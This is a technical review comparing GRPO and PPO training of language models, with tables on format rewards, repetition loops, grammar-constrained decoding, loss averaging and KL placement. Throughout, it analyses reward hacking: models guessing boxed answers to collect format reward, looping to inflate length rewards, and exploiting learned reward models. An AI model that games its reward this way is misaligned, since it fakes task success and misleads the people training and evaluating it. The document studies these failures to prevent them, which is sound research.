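For about the first 15 steps of GRPO, rewarding only the format improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B as much as rewarding correct answers did. These steps accounted for roughly 85% of the total improvement. The model trained only on format then stopped improving and had made no further gains by step 100. Another version of the reward also favoured responses of moderate length, provided the format was right. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on three mathematics benchmarks.

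| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B variant | Mathstral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.6 | 18.7 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 53.0 | 38.7 | 32.9 |
| Format only | 51.6 | 30.4 | 27.7 |
| Format and length | 56.8 | 35.7 | 31.8 |

Xin and colleagues interpret the results to mean that a format reward can raise accuracy without teaching any mathematics if the model already solves problems but presents its answers badly. Rewarding format alone produced 91% of the gain from rewarding correctness on the Qwen model, but only 59% on the Llama variant and 44% on Mathstral.

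On MATH500, at a sampling temperature of 0.6, the format-only model passed the format check 96.3% of the time and gave the right answer 70.1% of the time, so about a quarter of its responses were well formed but wrong.

In the same study, an output format caused repetition. Early in training, models wrote stacked copies of `\boxed`, which gave their responses a high share of duplicated text. The stacked copies disappeared after 15 steps, and repetition then stayed low. Xin and colleagues credit the combined format and length reward with preventing repetition, but the model trained only on correctness lost the same stacked boxes just as quickly, so neither a format reward nor a repetition term was needed to remove them.

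Whether a model repeats its boxed answer may depend on how the checker reads it. A program that reads only the last box could accept a response with many boxes. The extractor in Verma's book accepts a response only if it contains exactly one box, so a response with repeated boxes gets no reward. This rule discourages repetition, but it can also mark a correct response as unreadable.

Xin and colleagues did find later repetition of another kind. On a hard problem, one model kept restarting the same calculation with the phrase "step by step". They suggest that models may exploit a length reward by repeating text this way, as in the cosine-reward experiments by Yeo and colleagues. A check on the box could not prevent this, because the repeated text comes before the box.

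### Being paid for the format alone

A model can exploit a format reward when it can earn the reward without attempting the task. According to Verma, people training models often complain that the format reward reaches 1 while accuracy stays at zero. This happens because the model can put a number in a box even though it cannot yet solve the problems.

Suppose a well-formed response earns a reward of 0.2 and a correct one earns another 1. If the model reasons at length, many of its responses reach the token cap, so only 70% are well formed and 5% are correct. If it guesses immediately, all of its responses are well formed and 1% are correct. Reasoning earns an average of 0.19 and guessing earns 0.21, so the reward favours guessing.

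The remedy is to reward format only when the answer is correct. Reasoning then earns 0.06 and guessing earns 0.012. Verma recommends this, but it has a drawback at the start of training. If every answer in a group is wrong, the conditional reward gives them all zero, whereas a format reward added regardless of correctness can still teach the model to produce readable answers. The models in the study by Xin and colleagues learned the format quickly, so adding the format reward for a short initial period and then making it conditional would keep most of the benefit.

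*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* instead adds reward terms for specific violations. In two 3-billion-parameter models, these terms reduced early answers and reasoning outside the required tags while maintaining good accuracy, though the sample was small.

Models can also ignore a format that the reward doesn't check. *RLAR* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mixed tasks with three learned reward models. One set of mathematics problems required four hash marks before the answer, and another required the answer in a box. The trained models used the box everywhere, so they scored 0.00 on the problems that required hash marks, regardless of whether their arithmetic was correct. *RLAR* calls this format hacking, but it could equally be neglect, because the results do not show that using the wrong format earned a higher reward.

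GRPO may also fail to make a format fully reliable. In a post on Hugging Face's forum, *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a user training a 1.5-billion-parameter model reports that the format reward rose quickly and then stalled at about 0.96. The user suggests that once every response in a group passes, the advantage vanishes and the KL penalty pulls the model back towards its old format. This is plausible because with four responses per group and a pass rate of 0.96, 85% of groups contain no format failure. The user did not test the theory by removing the KL penalty.

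The user also found that imitating correctly formatted examples gave almost 100% adherence to the format. Adherence isn't always that high. Xin and colleagues got 88.7% from imitating reference solutions and 95.0% from imitating the model's own well-formed responses.

### Typhoon OCR 2

*Typhoon OCR 2* (Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete example of format and repetition in a real training recipe. The researchers trained models with 2 billion and 0.8 billion parameters to turn page images into structured text, mainly in Thai, English and Chinese. For a full page, the model writes a JSON list in reading order. Each entry has a type, a position on the page and the transcribed text, with tables in HTML and formulas in LaTeX.

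Both models first learned from about 420,000 examples and then went through GRPO. The reward for a response was

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it reaches the token cap without ending} \\ m \cdot \max(0.6,\; 1 - 0.1k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is a task score between 0 and 1, such as the similarity between the model's transcription and a reference, and $k$ is the number of kinds of structural error, including broken tables, unbalanced LaTeX braces, impossible positions and heavy repetition. A transcription with $m=0.75$, a broken table and heavy repetition ($k=2$) would earn 0.60. Output that a program can't parse for its task earns 0.

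Because the structural factor multiplies the task score, good structure earns no reward by itself. A response that reaches the cap of 6,144 tokens gets zero, which is a much harsher penalty than the one for repetition. If seven responses in a group of eight earn 0.75 and the eighth loops until it reaches the cap, the eighth's advantage is about −2.65. A response that loops but ends before the cap loses only 10% for the repetition, plus whatever the extra text takes off its task score. An accurate transcription that needs more tokens than the cap allows also gets zero.

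Nonesung and colleagues measured loops separately from the reward, by checking the finished text for repeated lines, repeated phrases and unusually high compressibility. The table shows results on 320 English and Thai pages with greedy decoding. Each result is an average of four runs, except for the starting 0.8B model, which was run once.

| Stage | Looping pages, 2B | Parsing score, 2B | Looping pages, 0.8B | Parsing score, 0.8B |
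|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 | 67.8 | 3 | 47.7 |
| After supervised training | 10.3 | 77.0 | 12.8 | 75.2 |
| After GRPO | 2.3 | 79.3 | 8.5 | 76.8 |

Supervised training made both models much better at reading pages but at least three times as likely to loop. GRPO brought the 2B model's loops below their level before supervised training and raised its parsing score by 2.3 points, a statistically clear gain. The smaller model still looped on 6 to 11 pages per run after GRPO, and its 1.3-point gain could be due to chance. Its training also used a different temperature, schedule and hardware, so its size may not explain the weaker results.

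Most of the 2B model's improvement in text accuracy came from about 14 pages that had failed before GRPO. Only five or six of those pages had looped. On one photographed textbook page, the supervised model wrote only the page number and stopped, but after GRPO it transcribed the page. The reward compares each response with the full reference, so it penalises stopping early as well as looping. This is an advantage over the repetition penalty in *DeLoop*, which agents learned to avoid by ending their tasks.

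The training temperature mattered because GRPO can penalise only the failures it samples. Before training, Nonesung and colleagues generated four responses to each of 160 prompts at several temperatures and counted how many responses reached the cap.

| Sampling | All tasks | Full-page JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.1% | 15.6% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 5.3% | 8.9% |
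| Temperature 1.0 | 1.4% | 2.3% |

They chose a sampling temperature of 0.8 for the 2B model to keep some failures in the training data while still getting varied responses. If every full-page prompt had the average failure rate, 53% of groups of eight would contain a capped response at 0.8, compared with 17% at 1.0. The higher temperature would therefore reduce the model's exposure to failures during training, as a repetition penalty during sampling would. In early runs at 1.0, loops under greedy decoding did not become rarer, although those runs also differed in other settings.

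During the main 2B run, the share of responses reaching the cap fell from 2.2% to 0.9%, while entropy stayed roughly stable. Updating only a small set of added weights also seems to have helped. The model trained this way looped on 5 pages, compared with 35 in a pilot that updated all the language model's weights.

A repetition penalty at inference time reduced looping much less than GRPO did. On an earlier supervised model, a penalty of 1.1, the only strength reported, cut the number of looping pages from 64 to 56. The two reductions aren't directly comparable, because that model looped far more than the one later trained with GRPO. Nonesung and colleagues warn that a penalty can also discourage legitimate repetition, such as the same digit in several table cells.

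The recipe shows that GRPO can reduce loops in structured output without a sampling penalty. Nobody tested the reward terms separately, so the reduction could come from the zero reward at the cap, the repetition rule, the task score or their combination. The recipe also used a KL penalty and skipped batches in which rewards were equal within every group.

### Grammar-constrained decoding

If the only aim is valid syntax, a program can enforce it directly. At each step, grammar-constrained decoding finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output, given what the model has already written. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the probabilities of the valid tokens and samples from them. For example, only a colon or whitespace can follow `{"name"` in JSON.

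The result always follows the grammar if the response finishes, but it can be a poor choice among the valid outputs. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the program deciding one token at a time. At each token, the program checks whether a valid ending exists but doesn't account for that ending's probability under the model.

Suppose a grammar allows only "real disaster" and "major success" as descriptions of an event that went well. The model gives "real" a probability of 0.03 and "major" 0.02, and the remaining 0.95 goes to words that the grammar forbids. The probability of "disaster" after "real" is 0.01, and the probability of "success" after "major" is 0.6. Masking the forbidden words and rescaling the rest at each step produces "real disaster" 60% of the time, because "disaster" is the only valid word after "real". But the model's probabilities for the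 two complete phrases are 0.0003 and 0.012, so "real disaster" should appear only about 2% of the time.

Beam search reduces this problem but requires more computation for every response. Tuccio and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. Their model samples outputs under the grammar, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each output on how likely it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Both scores are calculated without the grammar's rescaling, so a valid phrase with a very low probability under the frozen model gets a low score. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group.

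Across three tasks and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this improved greedy constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points. Both scores were necessary, because using only one sometimes made the model worse than it was without training. Rewarding likelihood alone tended to favour generic or degenerate outputs.

Like an n-gram ban, training under a grammar creates a sampler mismatch, because *GrammarRL* samples under the grammar but computes its update from the policy's unconstrained probabilities. Some of the resulting drift may help, since it can move the policy towards valid tokens. But the reward can't penalise invalid outputs, because the rollouts contain none. Tuccio and colleagues keep the grammar on after training, so their results don't show how often the model would follow the format without it.

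A grammar doesn't prevent loops either. Chen and Wang point out that it can't stop a model from repeating a valid record. A list that contains the same person 500 times is valid JSON unless the model reaches the token cap before closing the brackets. A grammar could limit the length of the list, but only if the developer knows how many records to expect.

A grammar can hide errors caused by a repetition penalty. In the list of people, the model should close the second record after `63`. The penalty lowers the probability of the closing brace, and the grammar still allows another digit. If the model writes a `7`, which has not appeared yet, the age becomes 637 and the JSON remains valid. Without the grammar, the penalty might have broken the syntax, and a parser would have caught the error.

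## Do PPO and GRPO differ in these failures?

Models trained with either PPO or GRPO can repeat themselves, exploit the reward or lose a required format. The algorithms differ in which tokens they penalize for a bad response, and in how they update the model when every response to a prompt earns the same reward. Other apparent differences come from how people use them. People have mostly used PPO with learned reward models, which are easier to exploit than the rule-based checkers mostly used with GRPO.

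None of the studies below directly compared how often PPO and GRPO produce loops or format failures. The comparison therefore rests partly on how each method updates the model and partly on experiments that measured something else, such as response length or how often a judge preferred the trained model.

### Blaming the token that starts a loop

Suppose a response reasons sensibly, then loops for thousands of tokens until it reaches the length cap and earns a reward of 0. If half the responses in its group are correct, GRPO gives every token in it an advantage of −1, including the sensible reasoning. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) notes that in a multi-turn conversation, GRPO applies the same advantage to every turn.

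PPO's critic can be more precise if it detects the loop. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.6 before the loop and 0.1 once the loop has begun. The table shows the advantages with $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$.

| Token | GRPO | PPO, critic recognises the loop at once | PPO, critic never recognises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens before the loop | −1 | −0.003 | 0 |
| First token of the loop | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
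| Middle of the loop | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last token before the cap | −1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

When PPO's critic is accurate, nearly all the negative advantage falls on the token that starts the loop. The later copies get almost none because the critic already predicts a low reward. When the critic is inaccurate, the negative advantage falls on the last few tokens before the length cap, long after the mistake. PPO then does worse than GRPO, which at least discourages every token in the loop.

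The advantages also depend on $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Even with the good critic, the sensible token 100 places before the loop gets an advantage of −0.6, the same as the token that starts the loop. Yeo and colleagues used a formula of this form for their repetition penalty, which may be one reason they needed a separate discount to keep the penalty local.

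A critic might learn to recognise loops quickly, since repeated text is easy to spot. None of these studies recorded what a critic predicts inside a loop, so PPO's benefit over GRPO here is still theoretical.

### GRPO's length bias

The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so training discourages each token of a long failure less than each token of a short one. With an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of 1/100 in a 100-token failure and 1/1,000 in a 1,000-token failure. In a loop that runs to a cap of 20,480 tokens, the weight per token is about 200 times smaller than in the 100-token failure. Among correct answers, the same averaging favours short ones.

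*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and proposed a corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). It divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the token cap. It also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

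Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using competition mathematics and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew at first in both runs. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had almost stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter after Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO's bias caused some of the growth that people had interpreted as better reasoning. They did not measure how much of the extra text was repetition.

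The second change in Dr. GRPO matters when the reward includes a repetition term. Suppose four responses are all correct and one loses 0.01 for repeating itself. GRPO gives that response an advantage of −1.73, while Dr. GRPO gives it −0.0075. Lowering the penalty's weight in Dr. GRPO therefore reduces its effect, even when the responses are otherwise tied.

The length bias comes from dividing by response length, and either PPO or GRPO can have it or avoid it. PPO's published objective doesn't divide by length, but the PPO code does in all five open-source projects that Liu and colleagues checked, including verl. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where every training text has the same length and the division is harmless.

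Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias does not affect GRPO very much, because the contributions of good and bad responses roughly balance within a step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, which clips whole responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes much of the bias to training on wrong answers. In its tests of a different method, a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers.

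The bias can also shorten outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, and dividing by length gave their tokens extra weight. This pushed the model towards listing fewer objects. The same could happen to a model that writes long JSON lists.

### Weighting every token equally

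*DAPO* gives every token in a group the same weight, so tokens in long wrong answers are no longer penalized less than tokens in short ones. But this weighting introduces another bias, which *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls sign-length coupling. If wrong answers are longer than right ones, they contribute more tokens and dominate the update.

Their alternative averages over all tokens in the responses with positive advantages, averages separately over all tokens in the responses with negative advantages, and weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. For example, a group might have two correct answers of 300 tokens each, a wrong answer of 300 tokens, and a wrong answer that loops for 1,500 tokens. The table gives each token's weight in units of 1/6,000.

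| Averaging rule | Correct answers | Short wrong answer | Looping wrong answer | Loop's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response first (original GRPO) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| All tokens equal (*DAPO*) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 63% |
| Balanced | 5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 42% |

Weighting tokens equally puts the most pressure on the loop. It also makes the net advantage in this group −0.5, while the other two rules make it zero. A developer who does this to fix the length bias can therefore bring back the drift towards repetition that an uncorrected sampling penalty causes.

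Huang and colleagues used each rule to train two models on two sets of mathematics problems. Wrong answers were usually longer, and with equal token weights the training loss drifted well away from zero. Balanced averaging had the best average accuracy at the end of training in three of the four settings, by 0.3, 0.3 and 2.1 points over the next best rule. It had the highest peak accuracy in only two. These results support the claim that balanced averaging loses less accuracy late in training than equal token weights do, but not the consistent improvement the paper describes. The researchers did not count loops.

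### Format tags in right and wrong answers

GRPO can also discourage format tags that the model used correctly. Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO*, show how this follows from giving each response a single advantage. Suppose four responses open with the same reasoning tag. Two are correct and have 900 tokens, and two are wrong and have 300. Under the original averaging rule, the total push on the tag is

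$$\frac{2}{900} - \frac{2}{300} \approx -0.0044$$

so the tag becomes less likely, although every response needed it. With equal token weights, the four advantages cancel. Closing tags are more exposed, because they appear at different positions and after different text. If a response closes its reasoning properly but then omits the answer tags, the closing tag shares the blame.

PPO with an accurate critic should mostly avoid this. A tag that every response uses doesn't change the expected reward, so the critic's error at that token is about zero.

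Simoni and colleagues trained LLaMA-8B with GRPO on school mathematics problems and saw the format reward rise and then decline. It fell below 9 after about 580 steps with a KL coefficient of $10^{-6}$ and after about 750 steps with a coefficient of 0.04. Entropy rose as the format got worse.

They attribute the damage to negative advantages on confident tokens, which they say GRPO penalises sharply. That conflicts with the gradient formula earlier in their paper, which makes the change in a sampled token's logit proportional to one minus its probability. The logit of a tag with a probability of 0.999 would hardly change in one update. The damage could still build up over many steps or begin at less certain tags, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause and had no PPO run for comparison.

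GTPO identifies tokens that appear at the same position in both good and bad responses, counting from the start or the end. It drops the negative updates on these tokens and doubles the positive ones. The GTPO paper reports more stable training without a KL penalty.

### When every response earns the same reward

A small experiment shows how completely GRPO can lose its signal. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance from that length, so a 20-character summary earned 0 and a 100-character one earned −80. The model wrote eight responses per post, each capped at 256 tokens.

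Before training had covered 1% of the data, the model was filling all 256 tokens with random numbers for every post. Since the responses all had the same length, they all had the same reward, and every advantage became zero. The reward stayed flat for the rest of the run.

Despite the title, this looks more like a collapse than reward hacking, because a 256-character response earns −236, far less than an ordinary short summary. The page doesn't explain why the model moved that way.

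Only the KL penalty still had any effect, because GRPO adds it to the loss separately from the advantages. The optimiser reduced the KL divergence to about 0.05, but the model did not recover. One likely reason is that the reference model also assigns high probability to more numbers after a long string of them, so the penalty on each further number is small. If 0.05 is an average per token, it adds up to about 13 nats over 256 tokens, so the reference model would almost never generate such a response from the prompt alone.

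PPO would not necessarily have recovered either. Once every response to every prompt earns −236, the critic learns to predict −236, and the advantages shrink to zero. No policy-gradient method can find a better direction when rewards don't vary.

In less extreme cases, PPO keeps some information that GRPO discards. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, all eight responses fail in 43% of GRPO groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. With a critic that predicts 0.1, each of those failures gets an overall advantage of about −0.1, so PPO still makes them slightly less likely. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) describes the dynamic sampling in *DAPO*, which keeps only groups whose rewards differ. This fills the batch with useful groups, but there would have been none to keep in the Reddit run.

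### The KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO includes its KL penalty in the reward, which the optimiser doesn't differentiate, so the penalty affects training only by lowering the rewards for certain tokens. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, so the optimiser differentiates it directly.

Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward doesn't require a critic. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, the manual for a critic-free method similar to GRPO, describes summing the penalty over the whole response and subtracting the total from the reward.

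PPO puts the KL penalty in the reward, so a token's advantage includes the penalties on later tokens. GRPO puts it in the loss, where it adjusts each next-token distribution separately, without accounting for what follows the sampled token. In principle, PPO's placement is therefore better at discouraging the first step towards a passage that the reference model would be very unlikely to write. Neither placement does much about an established loop, because the policy and the reference model both give the next repetition a probability close to 1.

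Moving the penalty for drift into the reward would work poorly with GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would magnify tiny differences in drift between responses whose rewards are otherwise equal. RLOO doesn't have this problem, because it subtracts the average reward of the other responses without rescaling.

A penalty in the loss can also react late. In the runs by Simoni and colleagues, the measured KL divergence stayed flat until about step 1,200, hundreds of steps after the format reward started to fall. None of these studies compared the two placements with everything else held fixed.

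Whether a training recipe includes a KL penalty depends mostly on the type of reward. Liu and colleagues explain that a learned reward model is accurate only for text like its training data, so developers use the penalty to keep the policy near that text. A rule-based checker works equally well on any text it can parse, so developers who use one often drop the penalty. A GRPO model trained without the penalty may drift further than a PPO model trained with it, but that difference comes from the missing penalty rather than from GRPO itself.

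### PPO and GRPO with the same kind of reward

The closest comparison of PPO and GRPO uses a learned reward model for both. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained four base models to be helpful in conversation, using PPO, GRPO and A2C, which has a critic but no clipping. They tracked the reward and the win rate, which is how often another language model preferred the trained model's answer to that of the model before reinforcement learning. A rising reward with a falling win rate indicates reward hacking, while in a collapse both fall. The table shows the results without any change to the reward.

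| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Hacking, gradual decline | Hacking, then collapse to a win rate of 0.40 | Stable, mild hacking late on |
| Gemma2-9B | Hacking, then collapse to 0 | Hacking, then collapse to 0 | Mild hacking late on |
| Llama3.1-8B | Hacking, then collapse | Stable | Hacking, from 0.68 to 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Stable | Stable | Stable, reaching 0.84 |

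PPO collapsed on two of the four models, while GRPO never collapsed, though it did hack the reward on Llama3.1-8B. Fu and colleagues think PPO's critic is the weak point, because very large rewards make its predictions unstable and the resulting advantages cause overly aggressive updates.

Their remedy supports this. It subtracts a reference response's reward from each response's reward and passes the difference through a logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The remedy prevented the collapses in PPO and A2C but helped GRPO less. It raised GRPO's final win rate from 0.52 to 0.62 on Llama3.1-8B, but the unmodified reward did slightly better on Qwen3-4B-Base. GRPO has less to gain because it has no critic and already removes the scale of the rewards by dividing by their standard deviation.

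The comparison is not controlled. On Llama3.1-8B, GRPO's learning rate was ten times PPO's, which might explain why GRPO hacked the reward there. The fairest comparison is on Gemma2-9B, where both methods used the same policy learning rate and amount of data. PPO collapsed on that model, while GRPO declined only slightly.

Sampler mismatch may also have contributed to the failures. The rollouts used a temperature of 0.9 with top-k and top-p truncation, and no correction for this appears in the published algorithm. Repeated updates on each batch, which are common in PPO, amplify such a mismatch. The number of updates can be set in either algorithm, though, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* makes four passes over each batch with GRPO.

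The study doesn't report repetition or format scores. In a related PPO experiment on Gemma2-2B, the average response length rose from 899 to 2,008 after reinforcement learning, and the model almost never beat its starting version. Fu and colleagues found three kinds of bad output in plain PPO training: strings of impressive words without meaning, excessively long responses, and on-topic text that didn't answer the question. Any of these could include repetition, but Fu and colleagues did not count it.

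An older experiment reverses the usual pairing by giving PPO an exact checker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model to combine three or four numbers into a target by arithmetic. A correct solution earned 1, and a wrong one in the right format earned 0.1. With this reward and no KL penalty, PPO kept improving.

With a learned reward model, accuracy rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. In a run with neither a KL penalty nor a limit on unusual tokens, accuracy quickly dropped to zero, and the model settled on certain wrong answers that the reward model scored fairly highly. The limit, which Zhang and colleagues call top-p regularisation, gave a response a reward of −40 if any of its tokens fell outside the reference model's top-p set at 0.95. They preferred it to a KL penalty, which either stopped the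 model from learning or was too weak to prevent the decline.

The algorithm was the same, which suggests that the source of the reward explains the difference. The learning rate, batch size and discount also differed, but the learning rate was ten times lower with the learned reward model, which should have slowed hacking. This evidence is old and comes from a very small model, but it fits the results on Llama3.1-8B, where the model hacked a learned reward when trained with GRPO, which has no critic.

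Even with an exact checker, PPO can produce these failures if another part of the reward is flawed. Yeo and colleagues used PPO with rule-based rewards to train models to solve mathematics problems, and the models still learned to repeat themselves because repetition increased their length reward. The incentive would have been the same under GRPO.

A direct test would train one base model with PPO and with GRPO, using the same reward, sampler, token cap, averaging rule and number of updates per batch. It would count loops and format failures before and after training, and record the critic's predictions inside the loops. Running each method once with a learned reward model and once with a checker would separate the algorithm's effect from the reward's.
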